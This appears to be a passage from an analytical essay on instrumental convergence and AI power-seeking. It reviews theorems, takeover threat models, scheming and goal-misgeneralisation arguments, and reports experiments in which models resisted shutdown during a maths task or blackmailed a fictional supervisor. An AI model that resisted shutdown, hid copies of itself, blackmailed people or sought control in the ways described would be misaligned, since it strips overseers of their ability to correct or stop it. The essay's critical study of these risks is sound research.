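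He also points out that the weights in the model come from outside, presumably from the designers, who could give the human region a large weight so that resources flow towards people. The example of the valley whose people wanted 10101010 shows why this might not be enough, since the machine must also value roughly what the people there value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that human preferences are complicated and independent of the machine's. Thorstad is right that their theorems don't support this claim.

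Finally, Thorstad suggests some simple repairs. Designers could ask the agent to estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and then multiply the act's utility by that probability or its square. Suppose stripping the valley has a utility of 1,000 and a probability of 5%, while leaving it alone has a utility of 10 and a probability of 99%. Multiplying by the probability gives 50 against 9.9, so the agent still strips the valley. Multiplying by the square gives 2.5 against 9.8, so it doesn't. But if stripping the valley had a utility of 10,000, the agent would strip it even when using the square. He also suggests that the agent ignore every act whose probability is below some threshold, which would work better here because no gain in utility could outweigh it. Each repair assumes that designers can get the agent to follow such a rule and estimate the probabilities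 honestly.

### From resisting shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Turner and colleagues, whose theorems suggest that agents tend to avoid shutdown. He thinks this result most naturally supports the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will resist being switched off. That claim is a useful reply to the objection that we could always switch such an agent off, so it helps support Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking will grow until people lose power for good. But it doesn't show that many agents would have such goals, just as the fact that bank robbers run from the police doesn't show that most people will rob banks.

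Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that an agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. He adds that seeking POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

A machine whose final goal is to save the whales can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to limit what people can do to it, even though that goal is harmless. This seems to be the best reply to Thorstad, who grants that the argument would succeed if agents saw the full disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. Whether they would see it that way depends on what other ways they have to prevent shutdown.

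Suppose a machine can achieve its goal only if it is still running in 100 years, and each year there is a 1% chance that people will switch it off. Its chance of lasting the century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it tries to seize control of everything, success will make it safe and failure will mean immediate shutdown. The attempt is worthwhile if it is more than 37% likely to succeed. Now suppose the machine can instead hide a copy of itself, or earn people's trust, and so reduce the annual risk to 0.1%. It then has about a 90% chance of lasting the century, and should try to seize control only if it is more than 90% likely to succeed.

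Easy ways to stay on therefore weaken the case for extreme ones. These easy measures help less when the goal is more distant, because even a 0.1% annual risk leaves only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. So the reply works for some agents, especially those with long-term goals and no easier way to protect themselves. To infer catastrophic pursuit from this, we would need to know how common such agents are.

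### When one agent's power reduces another's

On Tarsney's definition of power, everyone can have absolute power at once. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so deferential that if any of them suggested different toppings, the others would agree. Given how the others would respond, each friend can get any possible pizza with certainty.

The situation changes if Ann and Bob want different things and refuse to defer. If Ann can make sure the pizza has anchovies whatever Bob does, Bob can't make sure it has none. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous in such cases, so that an agent that seeks it will, to some extent, seek to disempower others. He leaves open exactly when this happens.

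Power that comes from deferential friends is also fragile, because it lasts only until one of them refuses. Similarly, a machine whose owner grants every request can do a great deal, and the owner has lost nothing. But if the machine expects the owner to refuse something important later, it has a reason to seek power that doesn't depend on the owner's consent.

A machine can also gain resources without taking any from people. Suppose people control 100 units of resources, and a machine creates another 200 and keeps them. People can still do whatever they could do with their 100 units, unless the machine uses its own to stop them. But if the two sides compete for something that only one can have, such as the final say over the law, people now have only a third of the resources instead of all of them, so they could lose without becoming any poorer.

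Gallow points out that removing humans could close off some of an agent's options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent that wants to keep its options open may therefore have a reason to keep people around. This is a good argument against expecting extermination, but a weaker one against expecting disempowerment. A machine that could remove people at any time, but hasn't, can still trade with them or study them, and it need not worry that they will switch it off. So a preference for options might lead it to keep people alive but disempowered.

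Gallow also notes that a bias towards preserving options differs from a bias towards maximizing the chance of keeping them, so an agent with only the first bias might not try to remove every threat to its options.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser with absolute power can get whatever it wants most, so it could not be in a better position.

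Perfect certainty is probably impossible, but an agent could do nearly as well without it. If it could give any outcome it chose a probability of 99%, its expected utility would be at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever it wanted. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power will tempt most expected-utility maximisers, except those whose prospects are already very good and those that would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

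Both exceptions fit the earlier model of a bid for power, in which fewer agents made a bid if they were content or if the attempt had large downsides. People can influence both conditions, by giving AI systems good prospects and by increasing the downsides of trying to seize power.

Near-absolute power is also hard to share. If the possible outcomes include how people live and who governs them, an agent can't be nearly certain of getting its way on those matters while people are able and willing to stop it. The temptation is therefore strongest when the agent's power would most threaten ours.

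### One dominant agent or many competing ones

The temptation would be weaker in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't expect anything close to absolute power. Seeking power there is usually risky, and Tarsney notes that it also rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. He thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how AI agents would behave in such a world.

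Competition could also prevent an agent from succeeding. Dung infers that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, then humanity will lose its power. That doesn't follow if there are several capable systems with different goals, because some of them might stop the others.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, offer a simple model of this. Suppose that any superintelligent AI has an illustrative 40% chance of sharing human values. If there is only one, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 40% of them will share human values, and if all the AIs bargain instead of fighting, the ones that share human values will get about 40% of the resources. A cautious person would prefer that share to a 40% chance of everything.

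Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the AIs may fight, that hostile ones may find it easy to destroy humanity even if friendly ones object, and that the friendly ones may be less capable. The model also assumes that the AIs get their values independently. If developers train all the AIs the same way, the AIs may all share human values or all lack them, and then many AIs would be no safer than one.

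Hostile AIs might also cooperate with one another against people. Bales (2024) suggests in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that this depends partly on whether people have anything to offer an alliance and whether AIs have better ways to cooperate with one another than with us.

### Agents that give some weight to human welfare

States compete for power but usually don't destroy one another. The critic Rory Svarc used this comparison to argue that AI systems might seek power but not want it enough to wipe people out, since they might give at least modest weight to human welfare. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but they point out that peace between states also relies on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power. People may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

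A machine that gives human welfare only modest weight might still spare people's lives. Suppose it controls a million regions, all equally useful to it, and people need only one. Leaving that region alone would reduce what the machine could achieve by about a millionth, so even a very small weight on human welfare would be enough. The reduction would be much larger early on, when the region where people live might be half of everything the machine could reach.

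The machine would also expect to lose far more by letting people keep the power to switch it off. If there were a 1% chance that they would use that power, the expected loss would be as large as from giving up 10,000 regions. It might therefore care enough about people to keep them alive and comfortable, but not enough to leave them in control.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that power-seeking would be more likely to lead to catastrophe if people treated AIs very badly, by constantly destroying them to replace them with better models, taking the products of their work and frustrating most of their goals. They divide the risk into the probability that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, the probability that people treat it very badly, and the probability of catastrophe if both happen. If these were 50%, 40% and 10%, the risk would be 2%. That may be enough for their purposes, because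 they use instrumental convergence as one consideration among several and need it to lower the chance of successful alignment by only a few percentage points.

### Loss of control and existential catastrophe

People who live comfortably under the control of machines have lost power in one sense but not every sense. Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

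Domination means that someone has illegitimate power over you. A basketball coach's power to decide how the players train and who plays where is legitimate, because the players consent to it and benefit from it. On some accounts, illegitimate power counts as domination even if nobody uses it, so a machine with such power over people could dominate them while leaving them alone. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, which requires such things as food, shelter and friendship. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

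These need not occur together, and none of them is the same as existential catastrophe, which Bostrom defines as the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential for desirable development.

| Outcome | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines could overrule people but never do | Yes, if unused power counts | No | No | Not in itself |
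| Machines make every major decision for ever, and people live well | Yes, if the power is illegitimate | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Machines seize the food supply, and people regain control after ten years | Yes, for ten years | Yes, for ten years | Perhaps, for ten years | No, unless the damage lasts |
| Machines kill everyone | Yes, until people die out | Yes | Yes | Yes, on most views |

The dispute in the second row is partly about values. If governing ourselves is an essential part of a good future, permanently losing that ability could be a catastrophe even if everyone is comfortable. Thorstad notes that some recent definitions count only bad outcomes as existential catastrophes. On those definitions, showing that people would permanently lose power isn't enough to establish an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's sixth premise, that disempowerment would destroy humanity's long-term potential,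 therefore needs a separate argument.

Bales mainly concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. Thorstad cites him as arguing that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe, but Bales mostly sets aside how bad each form would be.

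Tarsney describes several ways in which an AI's pursuit of power might be catastrophic. The loss of human power might be terrible in itself. The AI might go on to achieve a terrible final goal, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might kill or enslave people to stop them from threatening its power. We can't infer from instrumental convergence whether an AI has a terrible final goal.

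A loss of control that is not catastrophic at first could still lead to a catastrophe. Bales points out that humanity is partly protected from extinction because people who care whether it survives make many important decisions. Disenfranchisement would remove that protection, and people would then depend on whatever the machines happened to value.

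## From possible goals to the goals that training produces

What machines value will depend largely on how people train them, but most of the theorems about power don't account for training. They show that a result holds for some share of possible goals, which is not the probability that a trained system has one of those goals. Similarly, hardly any possible eight-letter strings are English words, but almost every eight-letter string between two spaces in a newspaper is a word, because journalists don't choose letters at random.

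### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad argues, against Turner and colleagues, that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. If most rearrangements of a machine's values favour staying on, that matters only if the machine could easily have had one of those sets of values instead. He thinks the most natural reading of their argument is that a machine wants to shut down only by luck, that a slightly different design or training environment would have made it resist shutdown, and that we should therefore expect many machines of this kind to resist.

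He answers with the example of the old lady, whom he would rather help than rob. With different parents, genes and upbringing he might have preferred to rob her, and perhaps some people do. But he could not easily have ended up with that preference, because the influences that formed his values strongly favoured helping. He thinks a superintelligent agent would be in a similar position, and would reliably conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity, even if its training data were flawed and its capacity for moral learning imperfect.

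This seems right as a criticism of the theorems. Turner and colleagues' model contains no learning, so it can't show which rearrangements are close to an agent's actual values. The claim about superintelligence is less secure, because a machine could reach the moral conclusion without caring about it, as the orthogonality thesis allows. Whether training makes machines care is the question at issue.

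The best reply drops the rearrangements that Thorstad finds far-fetched and keeps the rest. His upbringing settled how he feels about robbing old ladies partly because other people could see what he did and react to it. Presumably nobody has ever offered him control of the world with no risk of failure, so his upbringing shaped his attitude to that only indirectly. Training may likewise settle what a machine values in the situations it meets during training, but not in others. Goals that differ only in those other situations would look the same to the people training it.

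### How much selection a measure can survive

To get from a measure over goals to a prediction, we need a limit on how strongly training favours some goals over others. A simple bound, made up here as an illustration and not taken from the published theorems, shows how tight that limit must be.

Let M(S) be the measure of a set of goals S, and let T(S) be the probability that training produces a goal in S. Suppose training makes no set of goals more than K times as likely as the measure does:

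T(S) ≤ K × M(S) for every set S

If a share d of possible goals is harmless, then at most K × d of trained systems have harmless goals.

| K | Bits of selection | Ceiling on harmless systems if d is 1% | Ceiling if d is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 6.6 | None | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | None | None |

One bit of selection rules out half of all goals. If training does this and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged, each remaining goal becomes twice as likely. Seven halvings make each remaining goal 128 times as likely, so about seven bits of selection are enough to make the bound uninformative when d is 1%. Seven bits is very little, since a single multiple-choice question with four options can supply two, and developers correct their models on a vast number of examples.

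An empty bound doesn't show that trained systems are safe. It shows that the measure alone no longer tells us anything, and that we need to know which goals training removes. Suppose a harmful goal is r times as likely to survive training as a harmless one. The share of harmless goals among the survivors is then

d / (d + (1 − d) × r)

If d is 1%, this share is 50% when r is 1/100 and 99% when r is 1/10,000. But if harmful and harmless goals survive training equally often, the share stays at 1%, even if only a billionth of the original goals survive.

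### Retargetable training

Turner and colleagues left it to future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner and Tadepalli took a step in this direction by replacing the agent's goal with any parameter, θ, that influences a decision. It could be a utility function, the position of a dial, or the reward function that developers give to a training algorithm. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure produces an outcome in set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation φ reverses every decision in favour of A:

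whenever f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ)

Suppose a dial numbered from 1 to 6 switches a machine off at 1 and leaves it on at every other number. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers turns the "off" setting into a different "on" setting, so the theorem about multiple permutations implies that at least five times as many settings leave the machine on as switch it off. This holds even though the dial has no goals and does no planning. The theorem would not apply to a machine that switched itself off at every setting, because that machine would not be retargetable.

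For trained systems, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player begins with five possible actions, one of which is to go down a ladder. The learner in their example tries out actions, estimates their rewards and then keeps choosing the one with the highest estimate. In every orbit of reward functions, at least four times as many lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to go down.

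This tendency concerns only the first action, so it has nothing to do with power. If going down were the only way to survive, a learner that cared about later events would usually go down. Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider rewards for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Leaving the first room makes far more final screens possible, so an agent that maximises such a reward will leave under most reward functions. The guaranteed ratio is the number of final screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

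Real learning algorithms may not learn to leave the first room. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to do so. If the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end, changing the items' values therefore cannot make DQN leave. A better algorithm might learn to reach both a key in the first room and a sword three rooms away. If it stays for the key because the key has a higher value, swapping the two values will make it leave for the sword. (If it could finish with both items, it would do better to leave in either case, since both have positive value.) Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want algorithms they can direct at many tasks. They conclude that sufficiently advanced training would produce agents that seek power under most settings of the reward function.

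But developers don't choose the settings at random. A car with good steering is highly retargetable, and there are many more ways to steer it into a wall than to keep it on the road, yet good steering makes driving safer. The comparison fails if developers, unlike drivers, can't tell which settings lead to which goals. That depends on facts about training that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Goals that fit the training

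Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for the effects of training when they define the set of goals. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. The agent's training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which its behaviour in the states it visited during training is optimal. In their example, the video game CoinRun, if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

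They then place the agent in a state it never visited in training. It can shut down, which leads to a terminal state it also never visited, or do something else. Neither the terminal state nor the alternatives played any part in training, so we can swap their rewards and the resulting goal will still fit everything the agent did there.

Suppose a machine has learned to play chess and is now in an unfamiliar building, where it can shut down or go to any of nine rooms and stay there. Because shutdown can be swapped with any of the nine rooms, at least 90% of the compatible goals in each orbit favour staying on, ignoring ties. This is the same n/(n + 1) as in the counts without training. Training may have ruled out almost every goal, but it has not changed the share here.

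The result depends heavily on its assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list. They assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about the future, and that it collects the reward for shutdown only once. A room with a reward of 0.01 per step is then worth 10 at a discount rate of 0.999, so an agent would prefer it to a shutdown worth 1. Allowing negative rewards can reverse this preference. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes earlier work on an agent that shuts down as soon as it can, because its reward is zero at shutdown and negative everywhere else.

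The theorem also assumes that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it encountered in training. This excludes the ordinary case where an agent encounters something unfamiliar in the middle of familiar work. And because the terminal state is assumed to be new, the theorem doesn't cover agents that were shut down during training.

The proof also seems to require that the machine could not have reached the new states by its own choices during training. Suppose the unfamiliar building was next door during training, and the machine never went in. Its usual room is worth 1 per step, shutdown in the building is worth 5 once, and the other rooms there are worth nothing. At a discount rate of 0.99, staying in the usual room is worth 100 in total, so this goal fits the machine's behaviour. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the new rooms, that room is worth 5 per step,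 or about 500 in total, and a machine with the new goal would have gone next door. The new goal therefore doesn't fit the training. CoinRun satisfies the condition, because the player can't walk from one level into a level with the coin somewhere else.

The last assumption is that training selects at random from the compatible goals. This raises the problem of choosing a measure again, though over a smaller set of goals.

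New situations that closely resemble the old ones are easier to deal with. Gunter and colleagues suppose that every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down in fewer than N + 1, unless the agent "plays dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can destroy the guarantee if it adds such a state. The guarantee also requires us to know the reward function for which the agent is nearly optimal, and we don't know that if the agent may have learned the wrong goal.

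### Counting functions and counting networks

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the idea of a random draw altogether. They criticize an argument from Carlsmith's later report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training only so that it can gain power afterwards. The argument is that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers, so we should expect training to find a schemer.

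They point out that a similar argument would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. In the experiment they cite, a network trained on 992 of these pairs. The number of functions that add those 992 pairs correctly and give any answers to the rest has more than 430 million digits. If training drew one of these functions at random, the chance of getting a given new problem right would be 1 in 19,999. But networks do learn to solve new problems, and larger networks, which can represent more functions, usually do so better.

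Networks can fail to generalise, and researchers have deliberately trained image classifiers that score almost perfectly on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passes close to many such networks, yet it ends at one that is right 98.5% of the time. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer which kind of network training will find from which kind is most numerous. Carlsmith told them that he relies more on a looser version of the argument, on which the possibility of a schemer deserves real weight because there are many ways to end up with one. Belrose and Pope answer that people once said the same about networks that memorise their training data.

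They also doubt that an AI has a goal in the sense the argument requires. The argument suggests a machine with a slot for its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. They expect training to produce a collection of context-dependent habits instead, which people may or may not find useful to describe as pursuing a goal. If they are right, a uniform distribution over possible goals in the slot doesn't correspond to anything real in the AI. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

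In the comments on the essay, several people replied that it should count parameter settings instead of functions. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many settings produce the same function. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so if we count settings, we should expect networks to learn addition. One commenter argued that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing, because a short specification leaves more of the details free to vary.

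Another asked what the counting still contributed. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Once we weight the possibilities properly, it matters little how many there are. This seems right, and it means that a corrected counting argument is an argument about the weights.

The addition example is also limited because the network was tested on the same kind of problems it was trained on, and a schemer would do well on those too. The success of deep learning is strong evidence that training does not draw uniformly from all functions, but weaker evidence about how a machine would behave in situations its developers never tested.

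*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes the milder view that counts give some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train these systems. A discussion below the post includes a good comparison with biology. Most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, yet evolution has produced many animals with legs. A critic replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable measure, unless somebody built detailed information about human values into it. But training on human writing and human feedback may supply that information. Using numbers made up for illustration, the same critic gave a random superintelligent network a 1 in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly and then assumed that training would raise this to about a half, so almost all of the final estimate comes from assumptions about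 training.

### Wrong rewards, wrong lessons and hidden goals

A more direct case for concern, which Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment, relies on how training goes wrong. Its first premise is that people will soon build and use many kinds of misaligned agents. Its second is that such agents would probably seek power on a catastrophic scale. Supporters of the first premise point to three difficulties.

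Developers may reward the wrong thing. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

An agent may learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of CoinRun, where the developers rewarded the agent only for collecting the coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when ordinary training permits it. They imagine a mouse searching mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner. Suppose that going to the corner is a mistake in a share α of the training mazes, and that training may stop at any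 policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and α is no greater than ε, training may end with a mouse that always goes to the corner.

For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of mazes, the mouse's average shortfall from ignoring it is at most 0.01. A training process that tolerates a shortfall of 0.02 need not correct this. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of the mazes the mouse later meets, and going to the corner in those mazes produces a shortfall of more than 0.5, its average shortfall will be more than 0.45. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out the tendencies of real training that would make it likely or unlikely.

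Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese then keeps getting mazes where the cheese is not where it goes. If training brings the mouse within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case shortfall, its average score will be within ε of the best under any mixture of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind produced less misgeneralisation than ordinary training, but did not always prevent it. In CoinRun, according to a participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

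This is encouraging, but the guarantee assumes that developers can train the agent in the situations that matter and reward it correctly there. An opportunity to take over the world is hard to include in training. Developers can simulate one, but an agent that recognises the simulation may treat it as another exercise in which good behaviour is rewarded.

The third difficulty is that training may not remove a goal the agent hides. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could even strengthen such a goal. An agent with misaligned goals that expects its supervisors to punish bad behaviour will behave well, and the reward it gets will reinforce the goals behind that behaviour. In the earlier formula, r would then be close to 1. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point with its "behavioral selection model" of 2025, in which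 training favours whatever motivations produce the rewarded behaviour, and very different motivations can produce it equally well. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that the model leaves out what an AI might come to want after reflecting on its motives.

If two goals produce the same results in training, training's other tendencies determine which one the network learns. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that these tendencies may favour the wrong goal. Human values involve many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that meets the specification on most of the training data may be simpler for a network to learn. This is a good reason to expect some misalignment, but many shortcuts would be harmless. For example, a machine that had learned to agree with whatever its user said would be misaligned, but it might not seek control of the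 world.

### How wrong would the goals have to be?

Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely. A machine that slightly overvalued people's drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. He thinks the argument's second premise needs something like one of two extreme conditions. Under "catastrophic underweighting", the machine cares far less than it should about some kinds of human disempowerment. Under "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so strongly that a feasible amount of success would, in its view, outweigh the harm of disempowering people.

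He doubts that the three difficulties will produce anything so extreme. He argues that mistakes in a reward are most dangerous when a machine takes its instructions literally, and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also expects misgeneralisation to become less common as systems train on a wider range of situations. One of his examples is an agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests, and he notes that any current language model can explain why this is a mistake.

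These are reasonable grounds for doubting that capable systems will repeat the blunders of simple ones, but weaker grounds for thinking that capable systems will have good goals, since a model with a hidden goal would also refuse a request to infect people with tumours. But if good behaviour is not evidence of good goals, it is not evidence of bad ones either, so the argument from misalignment still needs positive support.

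His two conditions may also be less extreme than they sound. Suppose a machine assigns −1,000,000 to human disempowerment and an extra 0.001 to every cup of green tea that people drink. With control of the world's farmland, it could get people to drink ten billion more cups, worth 10,000,000. It will then disempower people, although it gives disempowerment a billion times the weight of a cup. This small error is dangerous only because the tea's total value has no limit. If that value could never exceed 1,000, the machine would leave people in control. People who are too fond of green tea don't usually value it without limit. We therefore need to know whether training tends to produce goals whose value keeps adding up.

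Underweighting might not require monstrous values either. People disagree about how bad it would be to live well under machines that made every major decision. A machine that learned its values from what people write and reward could easily give too little weight to avoiding that outcome, while still being strongly averse to giving anyone a tumour.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends the second premise against Sharadin's argument that extreme power generally serves a goal no better than moderate power. It argues that extreme power would serve many open-ended goals better, and that the step from misalignment to takeover at least deserves to be taken seriously. It also acknowledges that a very capable agent may find more direct ways to achieve its goal than gathering power. This is a fair answer to Sharadin's claim about what is useful, but to estimate the risk we would also have to know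 how often training produces open-ended goals, and how often agents with such goals lack a strong objection to taking power.

Tarsney warns that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals give only limited support to convergence in Bostrom's sense. Thorstad thinks that the argument for catastrophic risk needs such assumptions. Both may be right, because an argument about risk can succeed if enough of the goals that training is likely to produce favour power, even if most possible goals don't. How many of these likely goals favour power may depend on when training stops. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested successive versions of the language model OLMo-3 and found that the rate of behaviour such as resisting oversight or acquiring resources rose from 25.0% to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to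 11.8% by the end.

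## What trained models do in tests and in use

The OLMo-3 percentages come from written answers, and a language model can write about resisting shutdown without having a goal that shutdown would frustrate. Experiments in which models use tools give more direct evidence, but they can also mislead. A model may resist shutdown because someone told it to finish a job, or because it learned from many stories in which machines resist.

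### What a test would need

A test of the thesis needs agents with many different final goals. Suppose researchers trained fifty copies of a model, each to pursue a different goal, such as translating poems accurately or keeping a greenhouse warm. They could then give each copy control of the same office computer, where it could take extra computing time or block its own shutdown. If nearly all the copies did so, that would be good evidence for the pursuit claim. If only the copies with long calculations to finish did so, the evidence would apply only to goals that require long calculations.

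The test should also make each copy give up part of its goal, or run a risk, to get the means. Otherwise, an agent might take spare computing time even if it had almost no interest in it.

The researchers would also have to rule out more ordinary explanations. The copies might be role-playing because the prompt resembles fiction or a test. Their instructions might also imply the behaviour, as "finish the job whatever happens" implies staying switched on.

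### Written answers about instrumental goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The benchmark's 76 tasks concern evading shutdown, breaking into computers, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deceiving people and pretending to be aligned. Another language model judges whether each answer contains instrumental reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues used these tasks in their study of OLMo-3.

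On thirteen tasks, only the earliest version tested produced such reasoning, and on three, only the final version did. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. Most of the initial rise came before reinforcement learning on checkable problems began, since the rate had already reached 38% after training on preferred answers. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 36% to 22%.

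The judging is less reassuring. A second judge model scored the same answers and agreed with the first on 69% of them on average. At the peak they agreed on only 55%, when random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. Agreement rose to 88% for the final model, but the first judge found instrumental reasoning in only 12% of those answers, so a judge that always answered no would have agreed with it just as often.

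The answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. If training made the model reason for longer, it may have reached the limit before it wrote anything incriminating. Alparslan and colleagues did check the wording of the tasks, 41 of which use openly harmful language. Differences in framing explained about 15% of the variation in scores but did not account for the decline.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

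Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a message that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad, who reviews the experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

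The models had a task to finish, and nothing indicated that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over everything else.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models did not know which instruction to put first. When the team stated the priority clearly and explained how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting, even after being warned that a more capable system would replace them. A participant's one-week project, published by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with the clearer wording. Zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of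 up to about 3%.

Thorstad doubts that we can infer much from this experiment about whether models would resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The experiment used a single task, nothing the models did in it would have caused significant harm, and most of the resistance that continued under plain instructions came from Grok 4. These are good reasons to be cautious about inferring catastrophic pursuit from the results.

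The effect of clearer instructions is harder to interpret. A defender of the thesis can say that the models did what it predicts, because shutdown stood in the way of their goal and they prevented it until another instruction outweighed that goal. A machine could reason this way afresh on each task without any lasting desire to survive. This seems right, but it makes the danger depend on how reliably instructions can outweigh the reasoning. In this case one or two sentences were almost enough, but developers can write such sentences only for the means they have thought of.

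### Blackmail and the training that removed it

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, models managed a fictional company's email. A model could learn from the messages that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In one variation the models had no assigned goal and most still used blackmail, so an assigned goal cannot be the whole explanation. But the models may have been continuing a story, since the emails resemble the opening of a thriller.

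Anthropic's later work fits this suspicion fairly well. Anthropic traced the behaviour largely to the pre-trained model, which learns from text before any safety training, and found that chat-based safety training had failed to discourage the behaviour in settings with tools. Training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither had anything to do with the scenario.

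Training on examples of the model declining similar temptations reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote those examples to include the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma worked equally well.

No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic warns that training on close copies of a test may not improve behaviour elsewhere, and that its audits cannot yet rule out catastrophic autonomous action. If the blackmail came mainly from imitation, neither its occurrence nor its disappearance is strong evidence about whether models will reason their way to self-preservation.

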